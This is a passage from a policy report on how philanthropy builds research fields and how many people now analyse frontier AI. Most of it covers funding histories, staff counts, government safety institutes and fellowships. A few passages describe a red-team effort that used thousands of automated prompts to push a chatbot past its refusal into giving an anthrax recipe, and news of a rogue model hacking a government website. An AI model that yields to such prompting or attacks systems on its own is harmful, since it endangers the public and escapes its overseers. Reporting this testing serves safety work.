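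The MacArthur Foundation also tried to create permanent jobs. *MacArthur Launches $50 Million Science, Technology and Security Initiative* (2003) announced support for ten new tenured posts for scientists working on security. The foundation paid the salaries at first, on condition that the universities later took them over. Many universities used the money for posts they already had, but Cornell created a new one.

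Benedict counts the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, through which the United States helped Russia dismantle nuclear weapons, among the biggest policy successes to which these grants contributed. MacArthur had supported several people who developed the idea, including Ashton Carter, who had earlier written OTA's paper on missile defence. She says experts with MacArthur support discussed it with Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting around 1992. But Congress passed the first law in late 1991, so either the meeting was earlier or the programme did not begin there. Michael Krepon, an arms-control analyst whose own work MacArthur funded, also traces the plan to experts at Harvard, Stanford and the Brookings Institution in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*. Both he and Benedict had reason to think well of the grants. Still, having experts with a worked-out plan as the Soviet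 Union collapsed was almost certainly useful.

### When the money left

Ford turned to domestic causes after the Cold War. Harvard's centre had a Ford endowment and in 1997 found a new donor, the Belfer family, whose name it now carries. Cornell's programme also survived, but with more difficulty. In 1978 Ford had offered Cornell a $500,000 endowment if the university added $250,000 and paid at least $30,000 a year towards the programme. People who ran the programme say that Cornell never paid the annual sum and that its administrators later refused to acknowledge the debt. Ford's written conditions did little to protect the programme.

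The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts the foundation's spending on nuclear security at $460 million over three decades. From 2015 to 2020 the foundation gave about $100 million as a "Big Bet". It wanted the treaties and institutions that limit nuclear weapons to be more stable by 2025, and governments to have negotiated an agreement by 2030 on the material used to make the weapons.

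An outside firm, ORS Impact, reviewed progress up to mid-2020. It found that grantees had produced credible policy proposals and kept officials from rival countries talking, but that the strategy had no "clear line of sight" to either aim. By then the foundation had a new president, and its lead nuclear programme officer had left. The foundation decided to stop after a final round of grants worth $30 million.

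The MacArthur Foundation itself warned readers not to treat the review as a verdict on the wider field. It would be a poor one, because analysts can do excellent work on a treaty that Russia refuses to sign. Krepon argued that big problems need steady management and that every year without a nuclear war was a success. His standard is too generous, because every grant would meet it until a war began. A fairer test would be whether officials used the analysis and whether it turned out to be right.

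*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimated that private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues, including about $15 million from MacArthur. Alexandra Toma, who led an association of funders in the field, expected a newer donor, Longview Philanthropy, to make up about $10 million of the loss of MacArthur's funding. Even so, she predicted "with very high confidence" a massive and perhaps irreversible loss of talent.

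The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) drew on interviews with 68 people over 20 months. Nearly half of the ten core organisations had found some money to replace MacArthur's, but most were worried about keeping their work going. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of scarce money and poor working conditions. Many of the field's leaders had been in it for decades. If those reports are typical, the field was losing the newcomers MacArthur had just paid to bring in. The interviews ended in July 2024, too early to show whether the organisations would survive.

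### Hewlett and computer security

In 2014 the Hewlett Foundation in California began a similar effort on cyber policy, which covers computer security, encryption, surveillance and internet governance. It saw that companies and governments were spending heavily on security, but few people understood both the technology and the policy. Some engineers and policy experts distrusted each other. Hewlett first committed to five years, then extended the programme to ten and planned to leave in 2023.

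According to Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), Hewlett spent $163.6 million on the initiative, including 344 grants. It gave $15 million each to MIT, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, which together received more than a quarter of the total. Near the end of the initiative, it gave $5 million to $6 million each to four universities and colleges that serve minority students. Hewlett also supported think tanks such as Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and trained journalists to report on cyber issues.

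Informing Change, a consulting firm that Hewlett hired, found that enrolment in cyber programmes had risen at universities with grants, and that other universities had started their own. Researchers from the new think tanks had testified to Congress and taken government jobs. But demand for cyber policy graduates was still low, and engineers and policy experts remained divided.

Most of this evidence comes from interviews with Hewlett's staff, grantees, consultants and fellow funders, few of whom were neutral. Cyber attacks and election interference would have drawn people to the subject anyway. The Hewlett Foundation's *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative* concludes that the foundation's grants both created interest and benefited from interest that was growing for other reasons. That is plausible, but nobody can say how much of the growth the grants caused.

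Informing Change, which finished its work before Hewlett left, expected the university programmes to last but was unsure about the think tanks. Universities have fee-paying students and permanent departments, while a think tank with no endowment has to raise money for next year's salaries.

### Molecular nanotechnology and cryonics

The two failed fields Muehlhauser describes, molecular nanotechnology and cryonics, tried to build a technology rather than study its consequences, but analysts can run into the same trouble. Eric Drexler promoted molecular nanotechnology from the 1980s, and hoped that tiny machines called assemblers would build things atom by atom. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people whom medicine cannot save, in the hope that future doctors will revive them.

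Advocates of both ideas promoted them to the public before doing much technical work, and they won a lot of press coverage. This annoyed chemists and cryobiologists (scientists who study living things at low temperatures), who felt that ideas with no compelling evidence were getting more attention than their own research. Some also wrongly suspected that the publicity had brought in large sums of money. The advocates made things worse by writing dismissively about these scientists, who were best placed to join or vouch for them.

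According to Mike Darwin, a cryonicist, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists also changed the rules of their professional societies to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. Darwin was a party to the dispute, but even milder hostility than he describes would have made a career in cryonics unattractive. By about 2015, half a century after the practice began, cryonics companies had preserved only around 250 people.

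Drexler's ideas made nanotechnology famous and he helped to attract money to it, but he lost access to that money when the US government expanded its nanotechnology programme in 2003. Officials largely left him out and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which led to most of what people now call nanotechnology.

The simplest explanation is that the ideas were unlikely to work. Nobody has revived a frozen person or built Drexler's assembler, and Drexler could not have changed that by being more polite. Muehlhauser accepts that this might explain everything and is very uncertain whether the quarrels made any difference. Doctors also resented bioethicists, and the economists who moved into law schools told established scholars they were almost completely wrong, yet both fields prospered. Bioethicists had the support of judges and government commissions, and the economists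 had the support of economics departments, so they could get jobs and recognition without the approval of the people they had annoyed. Drexler, however, depended on the chemists, who had the laboratories and advised the government.

### What the successes had in common

| Field | Foundation money | Posts that could outlast it | Who wanted the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bioethics | $10–20 million, late 1960s and 1970s | Many, in medical schools and hospitals | Courts, hospitals, government commissions |
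| Law and economics | At least $4.45 million, 1985–89 | Many, in law schools | Judges and law professors |
| Nuclear security | Hundreds of millions, from 1973 | Some, at a few universities | Officials and Congress, with varying interest |
| Cyber policy | $163.6 million, 2014–23 | Some, mainly at universities | Government and companies, but few jobs for graduates |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Small | Very few | Almost nobody yet |

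The amount of foundation money does not explain why some fields became more secure than others. Bioethics and law and economics became secure on small sums because medical and law schools began to pay for the teaching. Nuclear security received far more, but many of its analysts worked for independent organisations that still needed the MacArthur Foundation's money after three decades.

A field seems more likely to last if it has permanent employers, an established discipline that accepts the work, and people who need the results. These usually reinforce one another, since a medical school that has to teach ethics will hire someone to do so. A funder can sometimes create the need for results, as Hartford did with exam questions and Manne did by teaching judges. But nobody could have arranged for the American Medical Association to abandon medical ethics, so the best result was partly luck.

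These cases are too few to separate the causes. They also probably overrepresent successes somewhat, because Muehlhauser needed cases with good histories, and historians may write more often about fields that succeeded. Suppose funders tried to build 100 fields and succeeded with 20. If historians wrote about 16 of the successes and 8 of the failures, two-thirds of the histories would be about successes, even though only one in five attempts succeeded. Donors supported molecular nanotechnology and cryonics for decades, which shows that money and persistence are not enough to build a field.

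Foundations do not choose fields at random, and may pick ones that are about to grow anyway, as Hewlett perhaps did with computer security. Environmentalism grew enormously in the 1960s and 1970s, and foundations funded many of its new organisations, but Muehlhauser thinks ordinary members and small donors contributed more to that growth.

### The trouble with one funder

A field that depends on one foundation can collapse when the foundation's trustees change their minds. If that foundation provides a share s of the money and leaves, the other donors must multiply their giving by 1/(1 − s) to keep the total steady. MacArthur gave about 32% of the private money for nuclear issues, so the others would have had to give about 1.5 times as much. If one foundation gives 80%, the others would have to give five times as much, which is rarely realistic.

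Having more funders helps less if they all follow the same fashions. The forum post *Research project idea* lists eight foundations, including Ford, Rockefeller, MacArthur and Hewlett, that had apparently stopped or cut their support for work on nuclear risk, or were about to. Hewlett was winding down its nuclear programme in 2014, the year it started its work on cyber policy. More than half of the nuclear programme's grant money had gone to five organisations, according to *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative*.

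A dominant funder can also decide which questions people ask, even if nobody falsifies a result. In 2015 Judith Reppy of Cornell and her colleague Catherine Kelleher asked MacArthur to support their work on abolishing nuclear weapons. By their account, its staff told them to study instead how small nuclear arsenals could remain stable. Six years later, MacArthur was paying for a network of researchers to challenge the theory of deterrence. Both subjects are reasonable, but a scholar with no other source of money would have had to change direction twice to suit MacArthur.

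Large grants may keep other donors away. Some of the people Informing Change interviewed thought Hewlett's early gifts had made other foundations feel unnecessary, and that those foundations might have joined if Hewlett had approached them as partners from the start. Toma describes a different problem, in which a sole funder sustains an organisation for years without giving it enough to do its job well.

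The usual defence of relying on a single funder is that the field would not exist without it. Krepon said that people like him could not have made a career of arms control without two large foundations, MacArthur and Carnegie. Informing Change thought it made sense for Hewlett to go first, because few foundations will pay for work whose results are uncertain and hard to measure, which is the public-good problem again. This defence is mostly right about a field's early years, but it is weaker for a funder that still dominates decades later and has done little to find other funders or to persuade universities to take over the salaries.

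A small group of donors can also correct its mistakes quickly if it is willing to listen to criticism. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that criticised almost everything conservative donors were doing in the law. For example, they had set up regional law firms that relied on local businesses that dropped their free-market principles whenever a regulation suited them. The report persuaded several foundations to move their money to new groups, including the Federalist Society, which became one of the most influential legal organisations in the country.

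## Who is analysing frontier AI now?

Foundations, governments and AI companies pay people to study frontier AI. The most detailed estimate of how many people do this work comes from two spreadsheets that Stephen McAleese compiled largely from organisations' websites.

### Counting the pool

For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese listed every organisation he could find that worked on AI safety. He split them into technical groups, which try to make AI systems safer or measure what they can do, and non-technical groups, which work on policy, governance and advocacy. He guessed how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each organisation had from its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work. An FTE is one person's full working year, so two half-time researchers count as one. He had made a similar estimate in 2022.

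| Type of work | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 | Implied growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

Some of this growth appears only because McAleese included more organisations the second time. Non-technical organisations founded by 2022 have nearly 300 FTEs on his new list, three times the total non-technical FTEs he counted for 2022. They may have grown, but he probably also missed many of their staff in 2022.

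When he instead fitted curves to his 2025 lists, he estimated that technical staff grew by 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%. Those rates are probably too low, because he assumed that every organisation had always been its present size, which would mean Google DeepMind had 30 safety researchers when it opened in 2010. The true rates are probably between these and his other estimates.

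One reader noticed that McAleese's revisions kept raising his figures for earlier years, and suggested that he might still be missing 50% to 100%. His guess for METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI models can do, was 31 FTEs, close to the 35 staff reported a year later in 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. But he gave 75 FTEs for Britain's AI Security Institute, which itself reports more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. The institute may have grown since his estimate, but large organisations are also harder to count from outside.

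The biggest gap is inside the companies. McAleese counted only teams that worked full-time on safety, and found a total of about 105 full-time equivalents at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The columnist Parmy Olson asked these companies and xAI for their own numbers, but they declined. For her column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), the business intelligence firm Glass.ai therefore searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. According to Mint's reprint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the firm found 373 people doing safety work among more than 11,000 employees.

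Glass.ai used a generous definition that included temporary fellows and people who report software flaws for a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still said the estimate was too low, but again refused to provide a better one. Replacing McAleese's company figures with Glass.ai's would raise his total to about 1,370.

University researchers are harder to find. In a 2024 online discussion, *what happened to the only 400 people work in ai safety*, McAleese suspected that their numbers had grown faster than those of the new organisations he was tracking. His list includes some professors' research groups, but it would probably leave out someone who studies how AI affects courts or wages without calling it AI safety.

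Other estimates are vaguer. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and it thinks many other AI risks have only tens. Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI. The charity's co-founder, Benjamin Todd, is fairly confident that thousands of people, rather than tens of thousands, work on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend). He says the charity commissioned newer estimates but has not published them. 80,000 Hours wants people to take these jobs, so it has a reason to emphasise how few people already do this work.

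Many of the people in these totals do not study a technology's consequences. About 79 of McAleese's non-technical FTEs work for groups he labels as advocacy. Most of the technical FTEs are trying to make AI systems behave better, which is closer to engineering. Counting only the evaluation and forecasting groups on the technical list and everyone outside advocacy on the non-technical list leaves about 515 FTEs. This count is rough because an advocacy group may employ a careful forecaster, and an evaluation group needs people to maintain its computers. Still, the number of clear analysts on his lists is closer to 500 than to 1,100.

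### Analysts and builders

CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States worked on developing AI in March 2026. Its researchers trained software to recognise adverts for jobs in designing, training, adapting, scaling up or deploying AI systems, and found 331,445 such adverts in 2025. They then estimated the workforce from a database of employee profiles. Their estimate is much smaller than earlier ones because they left out people who only use AI tools at work.

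CSET counted 519,000 American developers and McAleese counted 1,100 people working on AI safety worldwide, which gives about 470 developers for each safety worker. This ratio is a poor guide to whether there are enough analysts. It would be higher if CSET had counted developers worldwide, but most of the developers it did count do not work on frontier AI. The four companies that Glass.ai examined had about 11,000 employees in total, or roughly 30 for each person it identified as working on safety.

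Analysis also does not need to grow as fast as development, because any number of companies and governments can use the same published finding. When a reader of McAleese's post compared his total with the much larger number of jobs related to climate change, McAleese replied that discovering the law of gravitation took one person, while the Apollo programme took about 400,000.

A change in the ratio could be more informative than its level. Verdict's *Enterprises face technical and foundational AI skills shortages* cites an 85% rise in adverts for AI-related jobs between January 2024 and January 2026, or about 36% a year. This is faster than either estimate of the growth in technical safety staff. Job adverts don't measure employment directly, but if employment is growing at a similar rate, technical safety researchers are becoming a smaller share of the people who work on AI.

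### Which disciplines are involved?

McAleese sorted people by topic rather than training, so his count doesn't show how many are economists, lawyers or scholars of international relations. None of his categories is economics or law. More than half of the people he counted work on technical safety. About 120 of these belong to groups that study how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, and about 100 to groups that test what models can do.

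He did count people who describe their field as "AI governance" on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, and found 45 in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. This group could include people from most of the disciplines missing from his categories, but it could also include computer scientists. Scholars choose their own labels, and some may have added a fashionable one to work they were already doing.

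Wallsten's lists probably miss lawyers and strategists in particular. They leave out RAND, the Institute for Law & AI and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, although he cites work on advanced AI from all three. He also cites the legal scholar Jonas Schuett, who found that frontier AI developers lack management safeguards that are standard in the nuclear and aviation industries.

RAND now has a Center for the Geopolitics of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). One of its projects examines whether frightened governments would have a reason to strike first, a question that occupied RAND in the 1950s. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper Wright cited, predicts that rival states will sabotage any country that tries to dominate AI, and suggests that the threat of sabotage might deter the attempt.

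In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Mazarr considers this dangerous. Stopping a large country's AI programme would mean hitting hundreds of targets, which he thinks neither the United States nor China could do without nuclear weapons. Governments would have no obvious threshold for attacking, so each side would become close to paranoid in watching the other's laboratories. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, neither side could gain by attacking first.

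Mazarr would prefer both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to make their own power grids, computers and laboratories harder to damage. His proposal depends on AI improving in many small steps, which he expects but cannot show in advance. Wright thought the American foreign-policy establishment lacked this kind of strategic reasoning, but the proposal comes from a centre with long ties to that establishment.

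Economists are also analysing AI. For a 2025 collection on the political economy of AI, Steven Callander modelled regulation as a race between officials, who are learning about a new industry, and the industry, which is gaining the political power to shape its own rules. Waiting lets officials learn more but leaves them less able to act. The model is an economic version of the Collingridge dilemma in which lobbying, rather than habit and investment, makes a technology harder to control over time.

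The British government describes its AI Economics Institute as the first government-backed body in the world dedicated to studying AI's economic effects. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £23 million for it over three years. If a researcher costs £100,000 to £150,000 a year, including overheads, that would pay for roughly 50 to 75 people. For comparison, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the largest non-technical organisation outside government that McAleese lists, had about 40.

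These examples show that every discipline in the earlier worked example has people studying frontier AI, but not how many. A discipline with one excellent paper can still have far too few people to check it.

### What governments have built

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI systems and advise on their risks. Two larger international efforts review others' research. In the table, the staff figures for the American and European bodies are McAleese's 2025 guesses at how many people worked on AI safety, not their total staff.

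| Body | People | Money | Main task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Security Institute, Britain | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year, with another £120 million announced | Tests models, advises governments, funds research |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, United States | About 10 | About $10 million in 2026 | Tests models and develops standards |
| AI Office, European Union | About 50 | – | Oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models |
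| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts | – | Reviews the evidence on risks |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, United Nations | – | – | Assesses the evidence for governments |

Britain's institute is the most substantial of the testing bodies. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprinted New York Times report, describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used a program to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. The institute's testers also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. They pass such findings to the companies so that engineers can fix the problems.

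In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model. OTA took 18 months on average to complete a full assessment, but its analysts also worked out what Congress could do about a technology, while the institute was only measuring what one model could do. Still, a committee facing a new model every few months needs some answers as quickly as the institute produced its findings.

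The UK's AI Security Institute has a budget almost nine times that of its American counterpart. It can also use publicly owned supercomputers and has more than £15 million to give to outside researchers. It studies cyber attacks, attempts to influence people, and whether AI systems could escape human control. It also has a ready audience, and its directors wrote directly to the prime minister at the end of November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

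The institute relies on the companies for models to test and for experienced people. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, was the institute's chief technology officer until the government made her vice-chair. The Cabinet Office announced her appointment in September (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Other senior researchers came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People with this background know where to look for problems, although they may share the companies' assumptions.

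Companies give the UK's AI Security Institute access to their models voluntarily, and the American government can interfere with that access. According to reports in September, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. In October, Britain's AI minister said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder.

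The International AI Safety Report came out of the summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023, and more than 30 countries back it. Its 2026 edition describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems improve faster than researchers can gather evidence about their risks. It also finds that policymakers have little information about how companies identify and manage risks in practice.

The UN created its scientific panel in August 2025, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Wallsten points out that both the report and the UN panel summarise research rather than produce new frameworks for thinking about AI. An AI panel also has far less research to summarise than the climate panel had. Its members will probably have other jobs too, so adding them to McAleese's total would count many people twice. The panel may add to analytic capacity mainly by giving existing analysts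 more readers.

### Independent groups and company teams

Most of the independent groups are small. McAleese counts about 20 full-time-equivalent staff at CSET and, across his two lists, about 25 at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. METR has 35 staff and works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to assess their models. Governments, companies and religious groups have asked METR for help understanding what AI can do.

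METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wants a team many times larger and says she can raise the money but cannot find the people, even though METR advertises salaries of up to $503,000. This looks like the mentor shortage described earlier, in which funding grows faster than the supply of experienced staff. Barnes also has demanding standards, and may be turning away people who could learn the work. Either way, giving METR another $10 million would not quickly produce much more analysis.

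Funding matters more to the groups that study policy. Wallsten says that CSET, the Centre for the Governance of AI and parts of RAND do valuable work but depend on short grants. A researcher on a two-year grant has good reason to choose a question she can answer in two years, but the strategic questions Wallsten cares about may take ten. He wants a new institute to have an endowment that its donors can never take back, which would also protect it if a foundation lost interest.

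Foundations have been the main supporters of several of these groups, and sometimes do the analysis themselves. McAleese's list includes about 15 full-time-equivalent research staff at Open Philanthropy. A foundation with its own researchers can judge proposals better, but outside scholars then find it harder to get money for questions those researchers think are mistaken.

Companies pay for their own safety teams, which can study a model before anyone outside knows it exists, but managers can close those teams at any time. In 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Within a year the company had disbanded the team and both its leaders had left. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned and wrote of constant pressure to "set aside what matters most". Neither people who resign nor spokespeople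 who say that safety comes first are a representative sample of employees.

Anthropic objected that Glass.ai's count of 119 safety staff missed people in other teams who work daily to reduce risk. This is plausible because an engineer who makes it harder to steal a model may not have "safety" in her job title. But much of that work is building rather than analysis. A company could employ many such engineers and still have few people studying how its models will affect employment or elections.

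Governments and companies increasingly share the cost of new institutions. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Providing the credits will probably cost the companies much less than £200 million, but the lab's scientists would still find it awkward to lose them.

### How posts disappear

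The Future of Humanity Institute shrank for several years before Oxford closed it in April 2024. Wallsten reports that its annual funding once grew from about £1 million to several million pounds, largely from donors such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk's foundation. But according to the institute's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze hiring and fundraising at the institute from 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. An interdisciplinary centre is especially vulnerable to such decisions because there may be no department that wants to defend it.

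McAleese counts only ten technical researchers at the institute, so its closure makes little difference to his total. But Bostrom worked there, and so did Snodin and Kinniment when they studied how new fields grow. Its staff could take their knowledge to other jobs, but students with unusual questions lost a place to pursue them.

The US AI Safety Institute kept that name for less than two years. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary dismissed its earlier mission as "censorship". In March 2026 Wallsten thought its mission had changed completely, from safety to deregulation. By May the administration was considering rules for vetting AI models, with some similarities to the British approach. Staff who stayed throughout had to adjust to a new political purpose and then to the possibility of another. The institute's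 budget was about $10 million a year.

Wallsten thinks something similar happened to Britain's institute when the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025. That now looks too pessimistic. The new name suggested a narrower remit, but the institute still studies whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, and the government has since promised it much more money.

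AI companies' pay can draw analysts away from organisations like METR even if nobody shuts those organisations down. Verdict cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's stock-based pay in 2025, which excludes cash salaries, averaged $1.5 million across about 4,000 employees. METR's highest advertised salary is a third of that. The average overstates what a typical employee gets if a few senior people hold very large awards, and shares in a private company are not cash. But the gap is far larger than the $300,000 over two years in the earlier example of a researcher choosing between a university and a company.

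Some people turn down higher salaries to work at public institutes and non-profits. Xander Davies, who leads the British institute's team of testers, joined it after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, and Barnes left OpenAI to start METR. These organisations can offer work that a company may not allow, such as publishing a test that the company's own model failed. They will probably keep attracting people who care a lot about such work, but they will have more trouble recruiting those who care somewhat about it and also want higher pay.

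### After the alarm

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI might already be developing faster than people could control it. The same summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic caused security incidents during testing. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* also reports that a rogue OpenAI model hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in the widely used programming language PHP.

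All this certainly brought attention, which could also bring more analysts. If just one in ten of the people who signed the July letter left their jobs to study AI independently, there would be about 130 of them, almost four times METR's staff. But signing a letter is much easier than changing careers, and some signatories may believe they can do more good where they are.

Britain made the clearest new commitment. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by techUK, a trade body that had lobbied for some of the spending, puts the autumn Budget's AI security measures at more than £415 million. The AI Security Institute gets £120 million of this, or 29%. Most of the rest pays for defences, such as tools that find weaknesses in computer networks and a programme to detect dangerous germs. These may be good uses of money, but they mostly employ people to protect against AI's effects or to use AI against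 other threats, rather than to study what AI will do.

The government did not say in its announcement how many years the £120 million would cover. Spread over three years, it would raise the AI Security Institute's annual budget by about 60%. Staff numbers could grow by less, because testing needs expensive computing and the institute competes for the same scarce people as METR. In October the institute listed eight openings on its job board, at least four of which were only invitations to express an interest.

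*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October and commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. A commissioned report gives analysts an official audience and perhaps a few months' work, but it creates lasting capacity only if somebody keeps the team together after the report is finished.

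Hashim and Irwin also found that political action committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of money in the midterm elections. Some of the committees' donors might otherwise have supported research. The committees' success could still help analysts later if the new members of Congress want to know what to do about AI and are willing to fund research on it.

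## Which training routes, posts and institutes could bring in more people?

Most newcomers to AI safety research now start with a fellowship, in which they spend a few months on a project under a mentor. By spring 2026 more than twenty research fellowships had opened, and organisers expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish that year. Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

The programmes accept few applicants, but they may not choose them well. Some receive thousands of applications for each intake, so reviewers have little time for each one. A correlation of 0.5 between reviewers' scores and how well applicants would eventually do would be good for any selection method. Even then, if both were normally distributed, a programme that took the top-scoring 3% would catch only about a fifth of the applicants who would have been in the best 3%. Programmes could recover some of the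 others by referring near misses to each other. Several also leave places empty while turning people away.

### Where fellows go

MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, reports that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded an organisation. The share is lower for ML4Good, which has run more than twenty short courses in ten countries. Its founder writes in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that about 150 of its roughly 400 former students now work in the field, at places such as the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute. That count includes people at MATS, some of whom may be fellows rather than employees. A short course can be expected to place a smaller share of its students than a selective programme lasting months.

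The 80% figure can't apply to everyone who finishes in 2026. That would mean 1,600 to 2,000 new people in one year, and McAleese counted only 1,100 in the whole field in 2025. Even at the 40% annual growth rate calculated from his counts, the field would add only about 440. Some fellows are counted more than once, because people often go through three or four programmes in succession. Many of the rest will presumably return to university or take jobs elsewhere.

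Programmes rarely say what a place costs. Wallsten allows $100,000 to $150,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher, and at that rate three months costs $25,000 to $38,000 before anyone pays the mentors. The more useful figure is the cost of each person the field would not otherwise have had:

cost per additional person = c / (s × (1 − d))

Here c is the cost of a place, s is the share of fellows who stay, and d is the share of those stayers who would have joined anyway. If a place costs $40,000, 80% of fellows stay and half of those would have joined anyway, each additional person costs $100,000. If only 40% stay, that rises to $200,000. Nobody has a good estimate of d, but it is probably high for a programme that admits only the most committed 3% of applicants.

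Most of these fellows do technical research, much of which is closer to engineering than to the study of consequences. About fifteen to twenty programmes prepare people for policy and governance, and together they probably produce a few hundred fellows a year. At least a few of these programmes did not fill all their places, perhaps because they found too few suitable candidates.

### The people whom organisations cannot find

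Several people who run fellowships think the field is now shorter of people to manage programmes and run offices than of researchers. They say a research job attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a management or office job may attract hundreds of applicants of whom five or fewer are suitable. By their count, only about seven fellowships train people for such work, with some 300 places a year. The Generator Residency, a new scheme, planned to train another 15 to 30 in summer 2026.

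Analysts need these people, though most of them would not be analysts themselves. A group without a competent head of operations may be unable to hire its next five researchers. Analysts also need grantmakers, but only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work full-time for AI safety. Together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and they admit to leaving good proposals unfunded because nobody has time to read them properly.

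The evidence for this shortage comes largely from conversations that organisation leaders had with people who were about to launch programmes to fix it. It conflicts a little with the experience of METR, which has money but cannot find enough researchers. Both accounts could be true if every kind of job is short of experienced people. Managers told MATS that they hire selectively because they have nobody to supervise beginners. AI systems may make this worse by taking over the tasks that beginners used to learn on.

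There is very little public information about what policy organisations need. The few people who have asked say these organisations want people who understand both the technology and government, as well as experienced political operators. That is plausible, but it is weak grounds for spending large sums on any particular kind of training.

### Placements in government

A fellowship can also put a specialist inside a legislature or ministry for a year or two while somebody else pays the salary. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which opened in 2022, places people who know about AI or biotechnology in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

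Placing a specialist among legislative staff costs little more than one salary, and the specialist works close to the people who will use the analysis. It also helps fill gaps in staff's basic knowledge, which few research grants address. An American advocate who visited congressional offices in late 2024 and early 2025 met staff in at least five offices who did not know that existing whistleblower laws do not cover AI developers. A district office director asked him for something that would explain what a data centre is. A specialist working nearby could answer such questions in minutes.

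Staff in a member's office have little time for original analysis, however, because they have to produce speeches and amendments at short notice. Many posts also require citizenship, a security clearance or a move to the capital, which excludes many people in an international field. It also matters who pays the salary. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy's money supported Horizon fellows in offices working on AI legislation, and critics feared that the foundation was steering lawmakers towards the risks it cared about most. A legislature can avoid this suspicion by paying for the posts itself, as the British parliament's science office and Takano's bill would both allow.

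Supporters can point to former fellows who stayed in government, but evidence on whether offices with a specialist make better decisions is much harder to find. A programme with more willing offices than fellows could test this by assigning fellows to offices at random, then comparing the questions that members with and without a fellow ask at hearings.

### University posts and set-asides

Fellowships mostly attract people in their twenties. A fifty-year-old economist who has spent her career on labour markets, or a lawyer who has spent his on product liability, already has skills that beginners would need a decade to learn. Neither is likely to join a three-month programme, and both would face the pivot penalty if they changed subject entirely.

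One way to get their help is to fund a permanent chair. Wallsten budgets $200,000 to $300,000 a year for a senior scholar, including overheads. An endowment paying out 5% a year would need about $5 million to cover the middle of that range. He would pay $50,000 to $75,000 for a visit of three to six months, so the $250,000 that funds one professor for a year would bring in about four visitors, who would together spend perhaps eighteen months on the subject.

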